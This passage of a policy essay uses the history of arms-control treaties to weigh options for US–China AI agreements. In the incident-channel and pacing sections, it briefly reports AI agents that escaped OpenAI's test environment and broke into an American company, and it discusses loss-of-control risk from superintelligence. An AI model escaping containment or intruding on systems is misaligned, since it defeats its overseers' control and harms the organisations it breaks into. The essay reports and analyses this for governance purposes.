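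The row is surprising only if signing a treaty counts as success. The answer to the question about checking compliance correctly predicted trouble, as did the "dead zone" theory, which treats this convention as its one exception. Scharre and Lamberth rate the ban as generally successful, with some exceptions. That is fair for most members, but the largest exception was one of the two states whose restraint mattered most.

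The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it couldn't check whether others complied. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A government that has decided it can do without a weapon gives up little by signing, even if others may cheat. The old taboo against poison also helped. France and the Holy Roman Empire had agreed not to use poisoned bullets as early as 1675.

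### Battleships and the price of a race

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the guns and total tonnage of the largest warships in five navies. For every five tons that Britain or the United States could have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy less than two each.

No single battleship turned a country into a naval power, so this treaty is awkward for anyone who thinks that limits need a step in value. But each government cared mainly about the size of its fleet relative to the others. On the kind of slope where every doubling adds the same value, k, the gain from a race is

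gain = k × log₂(growth of own fleet / growth of rival's fleet)

If both fleets double, the gain is k × log₂(1), which is zero, but both governments have paid for a second fleet. The purpose of the treaty was to avoid the cost of a race, and freezing the ratio gave both governments the same balance for less money.

Cheating was also unattractive, because one extra ship added little and was hard to hide. The treaty had no verification provisions, perhaps because governments assumed they could see each other building such large vessels.

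The graded value of warships helps explain how the limits ended. There was no natural reason for Japan to have three tons to America's five, and Japan had resented the ratio for years. In the talks of 1935 it withdrew and announced that it would let the limits expire. The choice of which ships to limit also caused trouble. The 1922 treaty left out cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and after a failed attempt in 1927, the London treaty of 1930 finally covered them. Britain, France and the United States agreed on further limits in 1936, with a clause that raised them if Japan stayed out, but war ended the effort three years later.

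### Mines, before and after the invasion of Ukraine

States tried two kinds of agreement on landmines. A 1980 protocol regulated their use, requiring armies to keep mines away from civilians, for instance by fencing and marking minefields near towns. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Stricter rules needed the consent of every participant in the talks, including the states that used mines most, and only 14 governments supported a ban.

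Canada then bypassed those talks. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries did so in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

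The ban applied only to states that chose it, while the earlier protocol had to deal with the heaviest users, so comparing them is not quite a fair test of whether a ban works where rules about use do not. The ban is also incomplete, since its definition leaves out mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

Mines are cheap and simple, so nobody could have enforced the ban by withholding parts. This mattered little while members felt safe. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines to defend their territory. All five gave notice in the summer of 2025, and Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine could not legally follow them, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw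 during an armed conflict. It announced a "suspension" instead, which the other members rejected.

The treaty still binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), so five departures are a small loss in numbers. But the countries that left were the members with most reason to expect a Russian attack, and a disarmament treaty is most useful if it restrains states tempted to use the weapon. The effect on countries outside the treaty may be larger. The United States had largely kept to the ban without joining it, but in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on where American forces may use mines.

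Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again. No foreign supplier can stop them, and they don't need years of preparation. By contrast, a state that left the NPT without an enrichment plant or a reactor would still have to build one. States were able to agree on the mine ban without being able to control the inputs, but that control would have made leaving the treaty slower and more expensive.

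### Lasers that no army had yet

Lasers are widely available, and many armed forces could build one that blinds people permanently. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans only lasers designed for that purpose, and an inspector would struggle to tell what the designers intended. Even so, Scharre and Lamberth find no state that has fielded such a weapon.

The main reason is probably that armies give up so little under the ban. They may still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily, and lasers for other purposes. No army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, so no officers had careers or war plans built around them. The protocol is a success, but it is weak evidence about harder cases because nobody knows whether it would survive if blinding soldiers became a good way to win battles.

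### Scharre and Lamberth's rival account

Scharre and Lamberth argue that an agreement has the best chance when it is both desirable to states and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, defined broadly to include cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility depends on four practical conditions. The table lists the six criteria with some of their evidence.

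| Criterion | What favours an agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | The weapon gives no decisive or unique advantage | Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, and armies adopted it anyway |
| Perceived horror | People think it causes needless suffering or instability | States have kept to a ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't find |
| Clarity | Everyone can see where the line is | "No gas" held in the Second World War, while limits on bombing did not |
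| Ability to comply | Armed forces can obey the rule and still fight | Submarines could not follow the rules for attacking merchant ships |
| Ability to verify | States can see enough, with or without inspectors | Governments could watch each other build battleships |
| Number of states needed | Few states have to agree | The United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated missile treaties |

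The comparison of gas with bombing is particularly good evidence because it involves the same governments in the same war. Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared Britain would respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London at night by mistake, and Britain retaliated. Rules that allowed only some bombing left room for accidents and for gradual expansion from ships to military targets on land and finally to cities. Gas was easier to hold back because any use crossed an obvious line, and leaders could keep the shells in central stores instead of leaving the decision to local commanders.

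Submarines look much like battleships on the three questions and the question about checking, but the rules on their use collapsed because armed forces couldn't obey them. The London agreements of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and make sure its crew were safe before sinking it. But a submarine has no room for a ship's crew, and it is easy to ram or shell once it surfaces. Britain armed its merchant ships and, in the First World War, told them to open fire on submarines that seemed hostile. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

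### Which misses does it explain?

The rival account explains the treatment of gas, mines and blinding lasers well. Governments could have had all three, but they thought the military value was modest and the harm repugnant. It also explains the withdrawals from the mine ban, because the mines had not changed but their value to Russia's neighbours had risen. For biological weapons, it explains both why states signed the treaty and why the Soviet Union cheated. The taboo was old and the military value doubtful, but nobody could verify compliance.

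Battleships fit Scharre and Lamberth's account less well. Nobody thought the ships especially cruel, so Scharre and Lamberth have to stretch a weapon's "perceived horror" to include the risk of an expensive arms race. The other half of their account fits better, since only five states had to agree and the ships were easy to see.

Someone judging a new technology must also apply the criteria before knowing the result, and military value is hard to judge in advance. In 1899 many delegates at The Hague expected submarines to be useful only for defending coasts. In 1915 German commanders hoped that gas might break the stalemate. Judging military value in hindsight risks circular reasoning, because a weapon that states have given up will tend to look as if it wasn't worth much.

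Perceived horror is no easier to predict. Scharre and Lamberth concede that it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. Expanding bullets are forbidden to most soldiers, but police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. An assessor can observe an existing taboo but could not have predicted either of these two from the weapons' properties.

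The feasibility criteria are more useful in advance, because one can usually tell whether a proposed rule is simple, whether armed forces could obey it in a war, and how many governments would have to join. A sceptic in 1930 could have pointed out that submarines had no room for rescued crews. The American government had made much the same point in 1915.

Scharre and Lamberth published their paper in October 2022, so later events also provide a small test of it. They rated both the mine ban and the series of treaties that ended with New START as successful. But they warned that mines might seem more relevant to countries near Russia, and that China's nuclear build-up could complicate further American and Russian reductions. Within four years the five countries had left the mine ban and New START had expired without a successor. The warnings were good but not very bold, because Scharre and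 Lamberth gave no dates or probabilities, and Finland had already talked of leaving the mine ban in 2014.

These cases show that the questions should also cover demand, meaning what each state would give up by joining and whether something the treaty permits could do the same job. States gave up very little by banning blinding lasers, and dazzlers, which remained legal, could do much of the same job. For Finland after 2022, staying in the landmine ban meant going without a cheap way to slow an invading army.

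### New START and the limits of good properties

New START, which expired in February 2026, had most of the features that favor an arms control treaty. The items it limited were easy to count, and only two states had to agree because they had far more warheads than anyone else. Both had decades of practice in checking each other's missiles. But the treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two governments had used it in 2021, so keeping the limits required a new decision.

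The United States and Russia did not replace New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China, instead of taking up Moscow's offer to keep the limits. On 28 September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

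The demand for Chinese participation fits an older pattern. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because of concerns about North Korean and Iranian missiles. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, and American and Russian strategists had complained that it did not restrain China. In each case the weapons were about as easy to count as before, but more states' weapons mattered. An assessor can partly anticipate this by asking which other states are likely to have the technology in ten or fifteen years.

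The NPT is under a different kind of strain. Its members review it every few years, and at the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that the meetings of 2015 and 2022 also failed, so the last agreed document dates from 2010. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

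A final document needs the agreement of some 190 governments, so one objection can block it. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the obstacle was apparently the American demand for references to Iran's nuclear programme. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of their own disarmament, which they had promised to pursue as part of the treaty's original bargain.

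The NPT still binds its members after the failed conference, whereas New START has expired. The NPT has no expiry date, and North Korea is the only state that has ever left it. If New START had also been permanent, ending its limits would have required one government to withdraw openly, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A determined president could still have done that, but the limits would have continued if neither government acted.

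### Conditions that help and conditions that are necessary

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that some condition is necessary, so even five cases can do it. The ban on blinding lasers has worked although nobody can withhold the inputs. States agreed to a numerical cap on battleships although the ships' strategic impact was graded. The Geneva Protocol and the Washington Naval Treaty both restrained states for years without inspectors.

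The same cases are much weaker evidence that any condition is necessary. All five objects had concentrated harm, for example, but even if 45 percent of all successful treaties lacked that feature, five treaties picked at random would all have it about one time in twenty, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. These five are also well-known treaties, not a random sample, and the table omits weapons that states never managed to limit. The answers barely vary except on checking compliance, so the table can't show how much difference the other questions make. The 29 episodes used to test distinguishability and integration are better for that purpose because they include failures.

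Scharre and Lamberth's larger catalogue has 44 entries, from ancient India to the present. They rate only six as outright failures, all of them attempts to ban or regulate the use of a weapon in war. Limits on what states may build or deploy in peacetime more often lasted for a while and then collapsed, as the naval treaties and the INF Treaty did. This suggests asking how a proposed agreement is likely to fail. A rule about use is most at risk when fighting starts, and a cap when one party comes to dislike its share or a new rival appears.

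Even the ratings depend on when the treaties were assessed. The catalogue calls the naval limits "short lived" because they ended after 14 years. New START, which lasted 15 years, was still in force in 2022 and belongs to an entry rated "successful".

A way to detect violations comes closest to being necessary, at least for a treaty meant to restrain a government that wants to cheat. The Soviet biological programme is the clearest evidence of this. Treaties can gain signatures, and restrain governments that don't much want the weapon, without a way to detect violations. A treaty may also need to limit something narrow and clearly defined. The catalogue contains no successful limit on a whole general-purpose technology, but hardly anyone has tried to negotiate one.

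Control of inputs and binary strategic impact help with the narrower task of stopping states that don't yet have a weapon from getting one. The NPT depends on both more than the mine ban does, because it has to stop governments that might badly want a nuclear weapon from getting one while five other members keep theirs.

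## Which kinds of agreement suit general-purpose AI

Proposals for AI agreements differ widely in what they would require of governments and which part of AI they cover. The table applies the earlier questions, including what states would give up, to three things an agreement could cover.

| | All AI | Training runs above a set size | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm concentrated? | No, it comes from many ordinary uses | Partly, for the hardest cyberattacks and perhaps loss of control | Yes, in a single decision |
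| Can anyone withhold the inputs? | No | For a time, through chips | No |
| Strategic impact | Graded | Graded, with a possible step later | Slight gain in speed |
| What would states give up? | A large part of their economic growth | A possible lead over rivals | Very little |
| Can each side check? | No | Partly, with chip records and inspectors | Hardly |
| What might work | Common standards | Declarations, waits or caps | A promise to keep humans in control |

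AI in nuclear command is the only item in the table on which the United States and China have made a promise, even though its inputs are hard to control and compliance is hard to check. For large training runs, inputs are easier to control and compliance is easier to check, but the two governments have agreed to nothing about them because a limit could deny one of them something it wants.

### A promise about nuclear launch

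In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares this statement with later Chinese language about AI in general. A promise of this kind needs to set a clear limit and require governments to give up little, and this one does both. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would save a few minutes at most and risk a war nobody chose. Each government therefore has good reason to keep the promise whatever the other does, which partly makes up for the lack of inspections.

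The promise covers only the final decision, though. If an AI warning system wrongly reports an attack and a president orders retaliation, a human has still made that decision. China seems aware of the wider problem. Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that listed "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader pledge. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear. Armies can disagree about which operations are major, whereas a nuclear launch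 is easy to recognise. The requirement for human involvement could also be met by an officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a list drawn up by software.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The report by China's state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention the pledge. In that report, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

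Broader promises also require armies to give up more. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that Ukrainian drones damaged three data centres of the Russian company Yandex, and describes the drones as AI-powered autonomous weapons. A country that depends on such drones in a war would lose a great deal by giving them up.

### Warnings and incident channels

The United States and China have made the most progress on exchanging information. In September 2026 Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry later said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

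Trump and Xi then made the arrangement official at the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and the next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Both include a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

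It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and communication, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 10 November he said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and the governments may count that as the exchange. But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's later remarks mention a separate session or an incident channel already in operation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

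An incident channel doesn't require anyone to withhold an input or inspect a data centre, so it depends very little on the kind of technology involved. The two governments need only share an interest in avoiding a crisis that neither intended, and AI gives them that interest. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into an American company. The next ones might break into a Chinese bank, and Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack.

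A message explaining the accident helps only if Beijing believes it, since a deliberate attacker could send the same message. By Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,

chance that it was an accident = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of such intrusions that are accidents, r is the chance that a government reports an accident, and f is the chance that a deliberate attacker falsely reports one. Suppose a is 20 percent and r is 90 percent. If f is 30 percent, a report raises the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 20 to 43 percent. If f is 5 percent, the probability rises to 82 percent. Attackers have the least reason to lie before the victim has noticed anything, because a report would reveal the intrusion. A government that reports an accident early is therefore much more believable than one that claims an accident only after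 a complaint.

A communication channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

Lonergan prefers to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. The United States and the Soviet Union took many such steps during the Cold War. Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power, or include verification or enforcement.

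Lonergan is right if arms control means agreed limits, because neither government has limited anything. But Schelling and Halperin's first aim for arms control was to avoid a war that neither side wanted, and an incident channel serves that aim quite directly. An incident channel doesn't address the risk that a government or company builds something dangerous on purpose.

### Standards on the model of civil aviation

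In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn recommend building on organisations that already manage widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that institutions and national policies already govern nearly every area where people might use AI, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing, so governments should update these instead of founding an "IAEA for AI".

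International standards can work without much coercion, as they do in civil aviation. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agree on minimum safety standards, and national regulators certify aircraft and crews. Other countries must recognise certificates that meet the standards but may refuse those that don't, so an airline from a badly regulated country can lose access to foreign airports. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and most states cooperate because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other.

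This approach suits a technology with many uses and many owners. Most participants must gain more from following the common rules than from breaking them, but the inputs needn't be scarce and the technology needn't bring a sudden jump in strategic value. Commercial AI often meets this requirement. For example, a company that sells medical software would like one set of tests that every country accepts, and its customers would like to know that the software has passed them.

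It is much less true of military rivals. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds nationally enforced standards promising for the deployment of AI but less viable where developers or states are in a race to the bottom. A laboratory that skips safety tests on a model for sale may lose foreign customers, but if it uses the model only for its own research, it may gain several months on its rivals and lose nothing.

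The aviation and telecommunications bodies never solved this problem, because they mostly left military activity alone. The convention that created ICAO does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and the ITU's constitution lets members keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations. Horowitz and Kahn's proposal is probably the best for the scattered harms of everyday AI, but a standards body modelled on ICAO or the ITU would do little to govern military or intelligence AI programmes.

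### Waiting before the next model

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Mahmood attributes the change of mood to AI agents that escaped containment, attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research, and growing public anxiety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

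This is a proposal for national legislation, but two governments could agree to require the same wait. The wait would have a larger effect as AI speeds up its own development. In the earlier invented example, each doubling of capability takes 20 percent less time than the one before, and a rival follows the leader's path six months later.

| Who waits three months after each doubling | Time for the leader's first ten doublings | Leader's position |
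|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 27 months | 26 times as capable as the rival |
| Both | 54 months | 4 times as capable |
| Only the leader | 54 months | Loses its lead after two waits |

A shared wait gives testers more time and keeps the rivals closer together, which makes a sudden decisive advantage less likely. A side that waits alone uses up its lead. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, which would be enough for two to four waits of 90 days. The lead might last somewhat longer in practice, because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

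Pacing requires a small number of leading developers, which AI still has, and a way to tell when a laboratory begins using a new model internally. Internal use is hard to detect from outside because the same chips can run the new model for research or for ordinary customer work, so inspectors would probably need access to staff and internal records.

Critics also question the motives behind such proposals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Mahmood warns that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a non-binding proposal for internal safety controls and external audits, could give loss-making laboratories an excuse to cut spending. Even if both suspicions are justified, the waits could still be worthwhile. The suspicions are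 a reason to have people outside the industry decide which models need a wait and when it ends.

### Supply controls, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three more ambitious options and conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible.

One option is a nonproliferation regime combined with norms of use, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+". A few states would keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading and accept some restraint in how they used their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies, and suggest that it may have to be the foundation for AI too. They also warn that AI may have features that would make such a regime less effective than it was for nuclear weapons.

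The evidence since 2024 supports the warning, because governments can withhold chips only while a few countries make the best ones. China would have to join, although Mahmood estimates that it produces only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as America. Without China, the regime would exclude the country that is the main destination for smuggled chips and publishes most of the best open-weight models.

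In one respect, AI suits such a bargain better than nuclear technology does. A state can misuse a reactor it received under the NPT's bargain, but a country that used a foreign AI model over the internet would get most of the benefits without the weights, and the supplier could cut it off if it broke the rules. But few governments would like to depend that much on a foreign supplier. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and calls for a "fair and equitable" system, so joining a two-country cartel would be awkward for China.

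Verified limits on the development and use of AI would cover more risks because they would also bind the leading states. Daley's proposed duty to declare large training runs is a modest version of such limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that every verification problem has a technical solution. More worryingly, they know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

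The past treaties fit this pattern fairly well because they left states with substitutes. Navies kept their cruisers and submarines, the United States kept its nuclear weapons, and armies kept their dazzlers. A cap on training runs would also leave a substitute, because a state could run its permitted models for longer and on more chips. That should make the cap easier to accept, but would also make it less effective.

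The last option is an international monopoly, in which only a joint institution could do the most dangerous work. The Baruch Plan proposed this for atomic energy. A monopoly would make it pointless to race to be first, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to need less invasive monitoring than verified limits. If no state may train a frontier model, inspectors who find a large training run don't have to determine its purpose.

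They would still have to tell training from other uses of the same chips. The monopoly could avoid this problem only by owning every large data centre, including those that run much of the civilian economy. Emery-Xu and colleagues say countries could lose national sovereignty as a result. Whoever controlled the joint institution would also have extraordinary power, and its members would need to agree on who would control it before giving up their own programmes.

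### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most restrictive proposals would stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to control it. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They envisage a coalition led by the United States and China.

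The draft limits computation because nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to check. It would ban training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or further training an existing one with more than 10<sup>23</sup>. Smaller runs would be legal, but the larger ones among them would be monitored. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using today's models for ordinary purposes.

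These limits are strict, since the largest training runs of 2025 were probably more than a hundred times the proposed maximum. At 40 percent utilisation, about 320 H200s could reach the maximum in 90 days, while 16 H100s would need around five years. That explains the rule on small clusters, since a developer with fewer than 16 chips couldn't easily finish a banned run.

Better algorithms would gradually make a limit based only on computation ineffective. If their efficiency tripled every year, then after a little over four years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve as much as a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations does at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This is probably its most difficult provision, because inspectors would have to monitor what scientists work on, which is harder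 than counting chips. Testing a promising idea may take only a few people and a modest computer.

The temptation to cheat depends on what governments think superintelligence would do for them. In the earlier arithmetic, a step worth 100 required an 83 percent chance of detection when the penalty was 20. That assumed that the winner could control the prize. Suppose instead that a government sees a chance q of losing control of the system, at a cost of 400:

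expected gain = (1 − q) × 100 − q × 400

The gain disappears when q reaches 20 percent. A government that believed the risk was higher than that would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching, although it would still want to know what less worried governments were doing. Supporters of a ban think the risk is very high, so in their view each state would be giving up something that would probably destroy it.

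Sceptics such as Horowitz and Kahn doubt that premise, and even if superintelligence never became possible, a ban would do serious harm by holding back medical research and ordinary software along with the dangerous systems. The case for the draft therefore depends much more on how dangerous one thinks the technology is than on whether chips can be counted. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely would have reason to prefer declarations and waiting periods, which would give some warning and do far less harm.

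### Is political will what's missing?

Some advocates think that technical objections to a strong agreement are mostly an excuse. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues against sceptics that a deal with China could be made safe from cheating without futuristic technology. It proposes that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Scher and colleagues also believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

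Recent diplomacy gives this view some support. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Better inspection technology would not have changed any of these positions. China publicly speaks more favourably of coordination, but Lonergan notes that its current five-year plan also calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

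But comprehensive access for auditors depends on more than political will. It would solve the technical problem by exposing almost everything a company knows, including its training methods, its security weaknesses and any work for the armed forces. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control predicts that governments will refuse such access even when they would like a deal. The INF negotiators ran into the same problem. Methods that reveal less would make it easier for politicians to agree, so political will and verification research are partly complements.

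Lack of political will seems to be the main obstacle to the mildest agreements. The two governments could start sharing test methods or reporting incidents right away if they wanted to. But even if both wanted a cap on training or a ban on superintelligence, they would still face the problem of hidden computing clusters and research.

Mahmood describes policy hawks in Washington who favour an eventual deal but first want to close the loopholes in chip controls and extend the American lead by up to two years. They expect China to settle once it sees that later terms would be worse. Mahmood himself argues that strategic arms control has worked only between equals, or when the weaker side decided it could not win and chose to lock in its disadvantage. SALT II and New START, for example, gave both sides the same limits.

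The Washington Naval Treaty shows that rivals can agree to unequal shares, but also that the side with the smaller share may come to resent it and leave. An AI agreement that froze a large American lead might fail in the same way, unless it limited something both countries had to give up equally, such as undeclared training runs.

Another weakness of the hawks' plan is that extending the lead would make the United States less keen to negotiate, even if it made China keener. A government that is two years ahead and believes AI may soon give it a decisive advantage has little reason to stop. The best time to agree on a limit may be while neither side is confident of winning.

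## Where the nuclear comparison helps and where it misleads

Many proposals for AI agreements have a nuclear ancestor. "NPT+" adapts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international monopoly revives the Baruch Plan, and the incident channel resembles the warnings that Washington and Moscow give each other before missile launches. An ancestor doesn't show that an idea will work for AI. To find out whether a nuclear lesson transfers:

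1. Name a property that nuclear technology and AI share.
2. State the lesson and explain how it depends on that property.
3. List the differences that could affect the lesson, and check whether it survives them.

### A lesson that passes and one that fails

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the first American test. In 2022 the philosopher Toby Ord drew on this history to argue that AI laboratories shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful AI (summarised in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he argued, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for the research.

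In both nuclear weapons and AI, much of the value lies in knowledge that many people need to do their jobs. Most of the differences between them make secrets harder to keep in AI. Engineers move between competing companies, and companies sell their models' answers, from which rivals can learn. A thief who copies a model's weights also gets a finished product, while the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after stealing bomb designs. But stolen training methods are of limited use to a country without enough chips. On balance, the nuclear lesson about secrecy applies to AI, probably more strongly than to the bomb.

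The IAEA's method of accounting for plutonium does not suit chips, at least in its simple form. Nuclear weapons and AI both need a physical input, and the IAEA chooses an amount of that input large enough to matter and checks that nobody diverts that much. But this method works only if the amount stays the same from year to year and the finished product is hard to copy.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), why nobody can define a significant quantity of compute as the IAEA does for plutonium. Physics lets the IAEA work out its figure more or less in advance, whereas the amount of compute that matters depends heavily on data quality, training methods and system design. The compute needed for a given AI capability may also fall to a third each year. If the plutonium needed for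 a bomb had fallen that fast, the IAEA's 8 kilograms would have become 8 / 3<sup>5</sup> kilograms, or about 33 grams, after five years. To match AI, 33 diverted grams would also have to be enough for any number of bombs, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing.

The nuclear comparison still supports the weaker claim that inspectors can look for very large groups of chips, provided that governments keep lowering the threshold and don't expect to catch every small developer.

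The comparison can also mislead by misdescribing nuclear technology. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nonproliferation is easier because there is a sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. The line is sharp for a power reactor that runs on imported fuel, but an enrichment plant can serve either purpose. Vaynman and Volpe found that states could tolerate nuclear inspectors mainly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy. Someone who assumes a sharp line will try to label AI systems as civil or military, when it would be more useful to ask how much else an inspector of those systems would see.

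### What researchers use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a server for unpublished papers and the web for works on AI risk or governance that explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She added others from their reference lists. She excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. That left 43 works, which she sorted into four problem areas.

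| Problem area | Nuclear history and ideas | One of the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | The discovery of fission, wartime secrecy, the Baruch Plan | Rivals won't accept a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International security and strategy | Deterrence, arms races, nonproliferation | Investment in safety can raise the risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner |
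| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT, missile treaties | Chips are easier to verify than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power regulators, liability law | Developers should have to show that risks are below a limit set in advance |

Her central finding is that researchers use the comparison in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. They can draw concepts, warnings and policy ideas from it.

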